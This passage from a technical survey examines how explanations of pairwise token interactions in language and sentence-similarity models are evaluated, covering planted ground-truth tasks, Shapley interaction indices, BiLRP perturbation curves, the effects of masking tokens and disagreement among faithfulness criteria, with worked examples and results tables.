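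The Attribution Generalisation problem, as Jumelet and Zuidema call it, is how to show that results about explanations in small, controlled settings carry over to large models. They give two possible readings of their own results. The tests on artificial languages may not have predicted how the methods would perform on English, in which case the explanations are worse there. Or the tests did predict it, but RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than expected, in which case the explanations may be faithful and the dependency tree is the wrong ground truth for judging them.

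The table doesn't show which of these readings is right. If the second is, the table also can't be used to choose a replacement input, because a method with an ARR of 0.5 might describe RoBERTa better than one with 0.757. Jumelet and Zuidema nevertheless infer from the high scores that zero vectors are a better neutral value for RoBERTa, which assumes that the model uses dependency structure. Their comparison is also incomplete because it leaves out replacements that fit the surrounding words, the best general option on Dyck-2. They write that it would be premature to conclude that small artificial tasks cannot be predictive.

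The CoLA scores look stronger than they are when compared with 0.5, because words tend to be near their parents. In the sentence about sugar and butter, a table that ignored the model and ranked closer words higher would have an ARR of about 0.76, assuming that "into" depends on "mixed", each word's own cell is placed last and ties share a rank. Group ablation with the padding token scored 0.93 on the same sentence, so its score there reflects more than closeness. But Jumelet and Zuidema chose the sentence as an example of a high score, and do not report how a distance-only table would score on the whole dataset.

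Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured Shapley–Taylor interactions in BERT and GPT-2 while the models predicted words. Interactions weakened steadily as the two tokens moved apart, and position mattered more than anything else they examined. Among pairs the same distance apart, tokens with closer grammatical links still tended to interact more strongly, especially in BERT. RoBERTa's scores therefore probably reflect some use of syntax but also, to an unknown extent, how close the tokens are.

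Researchers could move from brackets to English more gradually by making the artificial language more realistic. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) trained language models on text from a large grammar that approximates the complexity of English, and suggests testing pair explanations on such models next. Researchers would still know the grammar exactly, but these models only come close to the best possible predictions, so the argument from perfect performance would weaken as the language became richer.

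### A formula and the model fitted to it

When the ground truth is a mathematical formula, an experimenter can run the explanation method on the formula itself, without training a network. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) does this with eight formulas for tables of numbers, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, where only x₃ and x₄ interact. Oh first treated each formula as the model, so any error had to come from the explanation method. Oh then fitted three kinds of model to 3,000 noisy examples and explained those instead. Errors in these explanations can come from the method, the fitted model or both.

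The table below shows results for k-SII, a variant of the Shapley index, and for Friedman's H-statistic, which gives each pair one score for a whole dataset. Precision is the share of true pairs among the k highest-scoring pairs, where k is the number of true pairs.

| Model explained | Precision of k-SII | Largest k-SII score for a false pair | Precision of H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
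| Random forest | 0.944 | 0.033 | 1.000 |
| XGBoost | 0.943 | 0.031 | 0.543 |
| Neural network | 0.948 | 0.022 | 0.152 |

The false-pair scores are in standard deviations of the model's output. k-SII makes no mistakes on the formulas. Its precision falls by five or six percentage points on the fitted models, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is less faithful. A fitted model can contain small interactions that the formula lacks, and a faithful method should report them, even though scoring against the formula would count them as false positives.

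The H-statistic ranks pairs perfectly on the formulas, but on the neural network only 15% of its top-ranked pairs are true ones. The network had evidently learnt the interactions, because k-SII, averaged over examples, ranked the true pairs first in every formula for the same network, so the fault must lie mostly with the H-statistic. A likely cause is that it measures interaction as a share of a pair's joint effect, and this share can be high even when the two inputs barely affect the output. A test on the formulas alone would have missed this weakness, which appeared even though the fitted models had only eight inputs.

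Comparing methods on the same model helped here because one of them succeeded. If all had failed, the cause would have been unclear. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring importance on the fitted model. Akhavan Rahnama describes another option, taking the ground truth from a transparent model such as logistic regression. But logistic regression adds up its inputs before the final conversion to a probability, so it could only test whether a method reports pairwise interactions where there are none.

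### One interaction, several correct sizes

Even when the formula is known, the right score for a pair depends on how one defines an interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* illustrates this with f = x₁ + I, where I = x₁x₂² is the interaction. Removing an input means setting it to zero, so removing either one makes I zero. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the interaction is 9 and the output is 10. Three methods divide the 10 as follows.

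| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | The pair, both directions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Serial Shapley value | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The serial Shapley value applies the Shapley value to its own output. The ordinary Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so x₁ gets 1 + I/2 when both inputs are present and 1 when x₂ is absent. The second round computes how much of that score is due to x₂. Adding x₂ raises the score by I/2 if x₁ is present and by nothing if it isn't, for an average of I/4. The effect of x₁ on x₂'s score is also I/4, so the two effects total I/2, or 4.5. The other half of the interaction goes to the scores for single inputs.

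The metagame paper regards this as leakage and argues that a faithful method must keep the interaction separate. That requirement is reasonable, particularly since x₂ has no effect on its own. But all three rows add up to 10, and each follows exactly from its method's definition. If an experimenter planted this interaction and took 9 as the true value, Integrated Hessians would appear to miss more than half of it, even with a perfect model and no numerical error.

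Definitions can also disagree about the sign. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) imagine 11 people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, because some pairs don't cooperate. The four-way difference for two people depends on how many others are already working. With no others it is 1.9, because the pair makes the task possible. It is −1.1 with one other and −0.1 with two or more.

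The Shapley index gives equal weight to each possible number of other inputs, from zero to nine, so its score is (1.9 − 1.1 − 8 × 0.1)/10 = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index puts more weight on small groups and gives +0.1. The Banzhaf index, which weights every possible group equally, gives −0.113, and the index that Tsai and colleagues propose gives −0.091. They consider a value near −0.1 the most sensible, since each pair lowers the output by 0.1. But the standard conditions that single out the Shapley value for individual inputs don't single out one index for pairs, so another condition has to be added, and the resulting index depends on which one is chosen.

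The same interaction value can also have different meanings. Oh considers two inputs that are each high or low with equal probability. If the rule is "at least one is high" and both are, the pair's Shapley interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because either input would have been enough. If the rule is "both are high" and only the first is, the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, because the low second input cancels the effect of the first.

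These disagreements disappear when a pair's joint effect is the same whatever else is in the input, because every weighted average of equal numbers is the same. In the digit-matching rule, each match adds exactly one point regardless of the other digits, so a 1 in the true table is hard to dispute. In the bracket classifier, a pair's joint effect depends on the rest of the input, which is a good reason to score it by rank. The effect probably also varies in a similarity model trained on ordinary language, given cases like "not good", so a planted table for that kind of similarity would have to specify which definition its numbers are based on.

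## Adding tokens in order of relevance: the perturbation test for similarity models

Planted rules provide ground truth only for models trained on the planted task. For ordinary models and sentences, Vasileiou and Eberle used a perturbation test. They blanked out a sentence, restored its tokens in the order the explanation ranked them, and measured how quickly the sentence's embedding returned to its original position.

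### From a table of pairs to a curve

The test requires one score per token, but the explanation gives one per pair of tokens. Sum-pooling computes a token's score by adding up the scores of all pairs that include it. The procedure for the first sentence in a sentence pair is as follows.

1. Add up each row of the table and rank the tokens from the highest sum to the lowest.
2. Replace every token in the sentence with the mask token, a placeholder that stands for a hidden word in BERT's training.
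3. Put the original tokens back in order of rank, 4% of the sentence at a time, until the sentence is complete.
4. At each step, encode the partly restored sentence and measure the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from its embedding to that of the full sentence.
5. Plot the distance against the share of tokens restored and take the area under this perturbation curve (AUPC).

The experimenter repeats this for the other sentence, using column sums, and averages the results over the whole dataset. A low area is good because it means the top-ranked tokens alone brought the embedding close to the original. SGPT, the GPT-type model in the experiment, has no mask token, so Vasileiou and Eberle started from a sequence of blank-space tokens instead.

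Take the made-up sentences "the dogs barked loudly" and "hounds howled", with this explanation:

| | hounds | howled | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| barked | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| loudly | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The order is "dogs", "barked", "loudly", "the". Suppose that the masked sentence starts at a distance of 10 from the original and that each word, when it returns, reduces the distance by exactly its row sum. The distances are then 10, 5, 2, 0 and 0. Writing d_k for the distance after step k of K, and joining the points with straight lines, the area is

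$$\text{AUPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{d_{k-1}+d_k}{2} = \frac{7.5 + 3.5 + 1 + 0}{4} = 3$$

Restoring the words in the opposite order gives distances of 10, 10, 8, 5 and 0, and an area of 7. Random orders give an average area of 5. In a real encoder the distances fall less regularly, because how far a word moves the embedding can depend on which other words are present, and the curve can rise for a while.

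The example restores a quarter of the sentence at a time, but steps of 4% give 25 steps per curve. Restoring tokens in proportional groups is still common. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that reason about pictures, does this because single-token steps would need a separate run of the model for every token. Grouping saves no model runs on short sentences. At 4% per step, a ten-token sentence gains a new token only every two or three steps, and the curve is flat in between. But using percentages lets the experimenter average curves from sentences of different lengths.

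Ali and colleagues had already run a similar test on classifiers of single texts. They started with a sequence of unknown-word tokens, restored the most relevant words first, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A sentence embedding has no correct class, so Vasileiou and Eberle replaced the probability with the distance to the original embedding. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, had made a similar substitution for encoders of images and heart recordings. They masked the most important inputs and measured how far the embedding moved. Masking the first few pixels moved it sharply, masking later ones moved it less, and every method they tried did better than choosing pixels at random.

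### Results on four models

Vasileiou and Eberle ran the test on the 1,379 test pairs of STSb and on BIOSSES, a set of 100 sentence pairs from biomedical articles. Besides BERT, SBERT and SGPT, they included mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages.

| Dataset | Model | Random order | Embedding products | H×P | BiLRP | BiLRP against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSb | BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 | −24% |
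| STSb | mBERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 | −20% |
| STSb | SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 | −16% |
| STSb | SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 | −7% |
| BIOSSES | BERT | 9.63 | 9.66 | 9.72 | 7.55 | −22% |
| BIOSSES | mBERT | 6.58 | 6.38 | 6.42 | 5.34 | −19% |
| BIOSSES | SBERT | 15.59 | 15.43 | 15.77 | 13.36 | −14% |
| BIOSSES | SGPT | 23.67 | 23.29 | 23.30 | 22.28 | −6% |

They write in the appendix to their paper that the 100 pairs come from SICK, another similarity dataset, but they label the results table BIOSSES. The label is probably right, since BIOSSES has exactly 100 pairs.

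BiLRP has the lowest average area in all eight rows, and Vasileiou and Eberle report that its lead over each of the other methods is statistically significant in every row (p ≤ 0.05). On SGPT, however, its average area for STSb is only 0.52 lower than that of H×P, while the areas have a spread of nearly 5 around their mean, so H×P may well give the better order for many individual sentences. SGPT is also the model for which BiLRP is applied without its special rule for the GeLU activation, which might partly explain the small gap.

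The simpler methods do surprisingly badly. On BERT, neither embedding products nor H×P beats a random order, and on STSb both are slightly worse. Sampling error doesn't explain this result. If the reported spread of about 1.5 is a standard deviation over sentence pairs, as it seems to be, the average over 1,379 pairs has a standard error of about 0.04, and H×P is 0.69 above random.

Doing worse than random is not unusual for gradient methods. *ICE* (2026) compared explanations of large language models with random ones in 56 English set-ups that deleted tokens. In 18 of them, the explanation did worse than random more often than better. Most of these 18 used gradient-based scores, which ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest and missed the words that mattered for the task. But Gradient × Input, the single-text relative of H×P, did well in the test of Ali and colleagues.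 On the film reviews mentioned earlier, where a random order scored 0.664, it achieved three quarters of LRP's improvement over random, while H×P on BERT achieves none of BiLRP's improvement.

The models and tasks differ, so there could be many reasons for this. One may be how negative scores are treated. Ranking tokens from highest to lowest score puts the most negative ones last. This makes sense when the experimenter tracks the probability of a class, because words that count against the class should be added late. It makes less sense with a distance, which measures movement in any direction. A word that lowers the similarity can move the embedding a lot, and without that word the restored sentence stays far from the original.

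For instance, suppose an embedding is a single number, the sum of contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three tokens, and the other sentence's embedding is 1. The full embedding is 2, and the token scores equal the contributions, so they are entirely correct. Restoring the tokens in the order 3, 1, −2 gives distances of 2, 1, 2 and 0, with an area of 1.33. Ranking the same scores by absolute size changes the order to 3, −2, 1, which gives distances of 2, 1, 1 and 0, with an area of 1.

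Ali and colleagues used both rankings, each with a suitable measure. They ranked by signed score when adding words to raise the probability, and by absolute score when removing the least relevant words and checking that the output stayed the same. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which explains a model that detects dementia from speech transcripts, also runs its tests with both rankings. Vasileiou and Eberle instead combined a signed ranking with a distance. H×P produced sizeable negative cells on the noun task, so this combination may have hurt its results more than BiLRP's. Repeating the test with absolute scores would show how much.

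### Areas on different scales

The areas in the table can't be compared across models, because they are in the units of each model's embeddings, which are arbitrary. Doubling every number in a model's embeddings doubles every distance, and therefore the area, but leaves all cosine similarities and token rankings unchanged. BiLRP has an area of 4.92 on mBERT and 22.70 on SGPT, but this doesn't mean that it explains mBERT better, since random orders also have a much smaller area on mBERT (6.16) than on SGPT (24.41).

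The percentages in the last column remove the scale, but they don't rank the models by how well BiLRP explains them, because they also depend on how much a good order can gain. If each of ten tokens brought the embedding closer by the same amount, whatever else was present, every order would have the same area and a perfect explanation would improve on random by 0%. BiLRP's 7% on SGPT could therefore be a poor result or nearly the best possible. An approximate upper limit would help to tell which. The experimenter could estimate one by trying every remaining token at each step and keeping the one that brings the embedding closest to the original, which takes 55 encodings for a ten-token sentence. Vasileiou and Eberle do not report such a limit. SGPT's curves also start from blank spaces instead of masks, and how a model responds to either is a separate problem.

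Another option is to measure the change with cosine similarity, as *RELAX* (2021) does for image embeddings. This puts all models on one scale but ignores the embedding's length, which matters when a model scores similarity with a dot product. If an embedding halves in length but keeps its direction, its cosine with the original is still 1, even though the model's similarity score with every other text is halved.

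### Equal sums, different pairs

Sum-pooling reduces a pair table to heatmaps, which can't show the pairing, as the "cheap flights" example illustrated. The effect on the test is easy to see with two of the "tea" and "milk" tables:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the model matches each word with itself, the diagonal table is exactly right and the anti-diagonal one is wrong in every cell. Their average cosine similarities (ACS) to the truth are 1 and 0. But every row and column sums to 1 in both tables, so the experimenter adds the tokens back in the same order for both, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Both tables therefore get the same curve and AUPC.

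The same is true of larger tables and tables without ties. Adding some amount to two cells at opposite corners of a rectangle, and subtracting it from the other two corners, leaves every row and column sum unchanged. In a table for a ten-token and a twelve-token text, 99 of the 120 cells can be chosen freely, and the sums then determine the other 21. Replacing each cell with its row sum times its column sum, divided by the total, removes the pairing altogether. For the guitar sentences from the noun-matching task, whose true table has a 1 at man–man and a 1 at guitar–guitar, this gives 0.5 for man–man, guitar–guitar, man–guitar and guitar–man, and leaves the AUPC unchanged.

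The algebra of the methods leads to the same conclusion. As Eberle and colleagues showed, each BiLRP cell is a sum of products of the two tokens' shares in the embeddings (C_sm and C′_tm in the earlier notation), so a row sum is

$$\sum_t R_{st} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} C_{sm}\sum_t C'_{tm} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} C_{sm}\,\phi_m(x')$$

where the last step assumes that the shares add up to the embedding. The individual tokens of the second text have dropped out, and only its embedding is left. A method could divide that embedding among "hounds" and "howled" in any way at all without changing the order in which "dogs" and "barked" go back.

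The test also doesn't need a pair explanation. On these Transformers, running ordinary LRP once on the first text, with the other embedding held fixed, gives the same token scores as summing BiLRP's rows, apart from the effect of biases. BiLRP takes 768 backward passes per sentence to compute the pair table, which sum-pooling then reduces to token scores. The perturbation test therefore evaluates LRP heatmaps for similarity, but not the extra computation that produces the pair table.

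Positive and negative cells can cancel too. If "hot" in one sentence has a cell of 3 with "warm" and −3 with "cold" in the other, its sum is zero, and the test adds it back along with the irrelevant words. Zero may be the right prediction of the total effect of "hot" on the similarity, but a reader of the table would still want to know about those two cells.

The lost information matters more when there are more things to match. Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into one picture, named between one and four of the objects in the caption, and checked whether explanations linked each word to its own object. The score is the share of relevance with the expected sign, and a random explanation gets 0.25. With one object named, Shapley values for single tokens scored 0.70 and Shapley interactions for pairs scored 0.83. With four named, the single-token score fell to 0.37, while the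 pair score was 0.86. This check assumes that the model matches words to the right objects, but even if it does, single-token scores can't show which word goes with which object.

The row sum is still a sensible measure of how much a token matters overall. Baniecki and colleagues prove that in their own framework, a single token's score is its individual term plus p times the sum of its pair scores, where p is the probability that any other token is present. A BiLRP table has no individual terms, so only the pair sums remain, and multiplying them all by the same p doesn't change their order.

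### An embedding can move while the similarity stays put

The explanation is about the similarity between two texts, but the test measures how far one text's embedding moves, and an embedding can move without changing the dot product. Suppose the first text has the embedding (1, 1) and the second has (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. If masking a word moves the first embedding to (1, 0), the distance from the original is 1, which is large for a vector of length 1.41, but the dot product is still 1. (The cosine would change from 0.71 to 1, but BiLRP explains the dot product.) A faithful explanation of the dot product should give that word a score of zero, and the test will penalize it for doing so.

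This can go badly wrong, as a slightly larger example shows. One text consists of "coffee", which adds (1, 0) to the text's embedding, and "yesterday", which adds (0, 3). The other text has the embedding (1, 0).

| Order | Distances | AUPC | Dot products |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" first | 3.16, 3, 0 | 2.29 | 0, 1, 1 |
| "yesterday" first | 3.16, 1, 0 | 1.29 | 0, 0, 1 |

All of the similarity comes from "coffee", and restoring it alone brings the dot product back to its full value. The correct table therefore puts "coffee" first and gets an area of 2.29. A table that wrongly assigns the similarity to "yesterday" gets 1.29. Random orders average 1.79, so the correct explanation looks worse than chance.

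The distance is the natural measure for the kind of explanation proposed by Crabbé and van der Schaar, who define the importance of an input as its contribution to the dot product of the embedding with itself. This amounts to replacing φ_m(x′) with φ_m(x) in the formula for the row sum. "Coffee" then gets 1 and "yesterday" gets 9, which add up to the squared length of the embedding, and "yesterday" rightly goes first. These scores don't depend on the other text, so a ranking that ignores it could have a lower AUPC than a perfect explanation of the similarity between the two texts. Such a ranking would be worth adding to the table of results as a comparison method, though a better score than BiLRP's would not be evidence against BiLRP.

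The two rankings become more alike as the two embeddings get closer in direction, because φ(x′) is then roughly a multiple of φ(x). Pairs of similar sentences should therefore be affected least. BiLRP's strong average performance suggests that the conflict is not severe on these datasets, though it may be for the dissimilar pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle do not report the areas separately by similarity.

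The distance does limit how much the similarity can change. The dot product changes by at most the distance times the length of the other embedding. If a partly restored sentence is within 0.1 of the original, its dot product with any embedding of length 1 is within 0.1 of the original value. So when a curve drops nearly to zero after a few tokens, those tokens are enough to nearly restore the sentence's similarity to every text with an embedding of that length. But most of the area under a typical curve comes from distances too large for this limit to be useful.

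Tracking the similarity itself would add only one dot product per step, since both embeddings are already available. Moeller and colleagues plot the similarity score in their tests on captions and pictures. Drawing the two curves side by side for sentences as well would show whether any method's rank depends on the choice of curve.

### What a low area is evidence for

Vasileiou and Eberle say they adapted a standard heatmap experiment by sum-pooling, because ordinary sentence pairs have no detailed ground truth to compare a table with. They use the perturbation test to measure how well an explanation picks out the tokens that affect the closeness of the sentence representations, and the noun-matching task to test whether it detects the right pairs. That division is reasonable, but elsewhere in the paper they cite the perturbation curves as showing how effective BiLRP is at "identifying the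 relevant interactions between tokens". The curves can't show this, because any table with the same sums would have produced them.

The perturbation results are good evidence for a narrower claim, that BiLRP's token sums carry information about which words the encoder relies on to place a sentence. A ranking unrelated to the model would have about the same area as a random order, and H×P shows that a plausible method can fail to do better. BiLRP beat random on four models and two kinds of text, one of them technical, without any training on a planted task and with γ fixed at zero. A bias towards repeated words is a less likely explanation here than for the noun-matching result, because ranking a repeated word highly helps only if restoring it moves the embedding towards the original.

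For some purposes, the token sums are enough. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a search model has learnt to disregard words such as "the" and "of". The study used integrated Jacobians to compute pair tables for queries and matching passages, then summed the scores for each passage token and compared stop words with content words. It didn't matter which query word a given "the" was paired with. A perturbation test of the summed scores, preferably one that tracks the similarity, would check the numbers that such a study uses.

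## What token removal measures, and why removal tests disagree

Perturbation curves, like most tests of token explanations, assume that if a token matters to the model, removing it will change the output. Removing one token at a time and recording each drop in the output gives the tokens' leave-one-out scores, which many researchers use to evaluate faster methods. The assumption can fail because a token can matter even if removing it changes nothing, and removing any token, useful or not, can change the output by making the input unusual.

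### Spare words and words that work together

In *Attributing to Interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris describe a classifier that has to recognise a long sentence as French. Replacing any one word with an English word hardly affects its confidence, because the words are redundant and the remaining ones are enough. Every leave-one-out score is therefore close to zero, even though the classifier got its answer from those words.

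Similarity models can have the same problem. Suppose a model pools by keeping the largest value in each dimension, and the vectors of "coffee" and "espresso" are both (1, 0). Deleting either word alone leaves the embedding unchanged, but deleting both removes the match with any other text about coffee.

Joint necessity is the opposite case. If a model recognises a snack only when "hot" and "dog" are both present, removing either word loses the whole effect, so leave-one-out credits the same effect twice. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both problems with two small models. Each has four inputs that are either present or absent. The first model adds 0.7 if at least one of inputs 1 and 2 is present, and 0.3 if at least one of inputs 3 and 4 is present. The second model adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. Both models output 1 when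 all four inputs are present.

| Input removed | Drop if one of each pair is enough | Drop if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the single drops | 0 | 2 |
| All four at once | 1 | 1 |

No list of single-token scores can match every removal result in the redundant case, where either of two inputs is enough on its own. Edin and colleagues point out that each score would have to be zero to match the removal of its own input, but the two scores would have to add up to one to match the removal of both.

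MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing a group of tokens together and comparing the drop with the sum of the drops from removing each token alone, which takes little compute. If the two differ, some of the tokens interact, but the check doesn't identify which. If they match, either the tokens don't interact or their interactions cancel out.

Redundancy can also be hard to tell apart from a bad explanation. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five explanation methods on models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. For two of the five proteins, masking the top-ranked positions barely lowered one model's prediction, whichever method ranked them. They take this as a sign that no method reliably finds what drives the model. But both proteins prefer DNA with a skewed mix of letters, and a model that relied on the overall mix would not need any particular position.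 The insertion test partly supports their reading. Redundancy should make a prediction recover quickly as positions return, but for one of these two proteins the recovery was markedly worse than for the others.

### Half-masked sentences

A sentence with half of its words masked is unlike almost anything in a model's training data, so the model's response may reflect the masking more than the missing words. BERT's training inputs included mask tokens, but in no more than about 15% of positions. The perturbation curves for similarity models start from a fully masked sentence.

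Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removal produces such inputs. They altered the top-ranked tokens in sentences from film reviews and called the result off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the range over three explanation methods for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. In the last row, a separate editor model wrote replacement words.

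| What happens to the token | Off-distribution, model fine-tuned on the task | Off-distribution, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token replaces it | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Attention ignores it | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Editor model rewrites it | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–11% |

The problem evidently depends on the model. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are encouraging, but they show only that it doesn't assign the altered sentences low probability, not that its outputs for them are sensible.

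Some recent work is more optimistic about token removal than these results justify. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks words in prompts for large language models because, it argues, a mask token introduces no off-distribution artefacts. This is clearly untrue of the instruction-tuned Gemma. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) prefers to hide tokens from attention because this excludes them completely. Hiding does exclude them, but the remaining text can still be off-distribution for the model.

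Tests that start from a blank input rely most on off-distribution inputs. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier. Insertion restores the most important pixels to a blank image, and 80% of its score came from steps at which the image was far off-distribution. Deletion removes those pixels from the original image, and 80% of its score came from steps at which the image was mostly not far off-distribution. Insertion ranked the methods more consistently across different replacement inputs, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because they think insertion favours whichever method brings the image back on-distribution soonest, whatever the blank image looks like. The perturbation test for similarity models is also an insertion test, so its consistent results could have a similar cause.

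### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to replace a token with something more natural. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three ways to treat a feature as "absent": replace it with a fixed value, average over values drawn without regard to the other features, or average over values that fit the other features. For the missing word in "she drank a cup of ___", the replacements could be a mask token, any word from a dictionary, or words such as "tea" and "coffee", respectively.

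Replacing a token with a word that fits the context keeps the sentence natural, but it can hide what the model uses. In "New York City", the most likely replacement for "York" is "York" itself, so the output hardly changes even if the model relies on that word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh partly avoid this by using an editor model to change the classifier's answer and recording how many tokens it has to rewrite. Their rankings of explanation methods agreed across three editors but differed from the rankings they got with masks or erasure. Their method requires fine-tuning an editor, and the result depends partly on how good the editor is. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* leaves out generated replacements for images for a similar reason.

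Another remedy is to retrain the model. ROAR removes from the data the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, point out that every explanation method then needs its own retrained model, and that the pattern of removed features can itself reveal the right answer. They instead fine-tune one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then test explanations on that copy without removing a larger share of the input than was masked in training. This needs only one extra model and keeps the explanation out of the training, but it still measures the copy's behaviour, not the original's. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that neither approach works for a model that outsiders can only query.

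Another option, which takes less work, is to subtract a control. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) measures how much the model's output changes when part of a heart scan is replaced, then subtracts the change from replacing an equally large area elsewhere. For a sentence, the control could be an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. This removes the average effect of masking if masking disturbs the model about equally everywhere.

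Comparing methods at equal amounts also matters because a method can score well by keeping more words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. Random scores kept about 80 words per review and did better than six of the seven real methods, which mostly kept about 20. When Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, random scores had the lowest average on the test of keeping important words. But on the matching test of removing important words, random scores still beat at least two of the eight methods on each of two models. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs are still unnatural.

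The best possible score also depends on the model, and normalisation corrects for this. When Edin and colleagues remove inputs one by one and average the drops, the highest possible average is 0.6 for their redundant model and 0.925 for the one that needs both inputs. They rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any removal order can reach. Rescaling often changed which models seemed best explained, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model.

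Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is impossible for all but the shortest texts. An approximate search that kept the five best partial orders at each step took about a minute for a 100-token text on BERT and ten minutes for 512 tokens. On one set of news articles, the search had to keep 1,000 partial orders at each step. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words there have an effect only when removed together, which a narrow search would miss. The limit proposed earlier for perturbation curves, which takes little computation and keeps only the best token at each step, could fail in the same way.

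### Three criteria, three winners

Removal tests can disagree even if the model's response to every altered input is beyond suspicion. Three common criteria illustrate this. Let s(x) be the model's score for the full text and R a set of tokens that an explanation selects as important, usually its top few. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing those tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only them:

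$$\text{Comp}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Suff}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good, because the model should miss the important tokens. Low sufficiency is good, because those tokens should support the score by themselves. Infidelity uses the explanation's actual scores φ_i. For randomly chosen sets D of tokens to remove, it compares the sum of their scores with the real drop:

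$$\text{Infid}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in D}\phi_i - \big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus D})\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. The test that Baniecki and colleagues use for similarity explanations is a close relative.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that each pair of these criteria can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four inputs, here called tokens 1 to 4, and a full score of 20. Infidelity here uses single removals, and removing token 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The other two criteria use each explanation's top two tokens, which requires the scores for some pairs. The score is 1 with only tokens 1 and 2, 7 with only 2 and 3, 5 with only 1 and 4, and 6 with only 3 and 4.

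| Explanation | Scores for tokens 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A lists the leave-one-out drops, so its infidelity is zero. It doesn't show that tokens 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other. Removing token 3 alone lowers the score by 2 and removing token 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Explanation C picks this pair and does best on comprehensiveness. Explanation B does best on sufficiency because it picks tokens 2 and 3, the pair that gives the highest score when all other tokens are removed.

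A's perfect infidelity score also depends on removing one token at a time. Removing tokens 3 and 4 together causes a drop of 19, but A predicts a drop of 3. C's prediction of 7 is closer.

### Unfinished definition or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues split each criterion into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. They reconstruct eight published criteria this way, including these four.

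| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and real change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random token sets of one size | Real drop, paired with the summed scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Text without the selected tokens | A large drop is good | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected tokens | A small drop is good | One comparison |

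They conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim. A list of highlighted tokens could mean that the prediction depends on those tokens or that they are enough to support it. On this view, the criteria disagree because they test different claims, and the right criterion depends on what the explanation is for.

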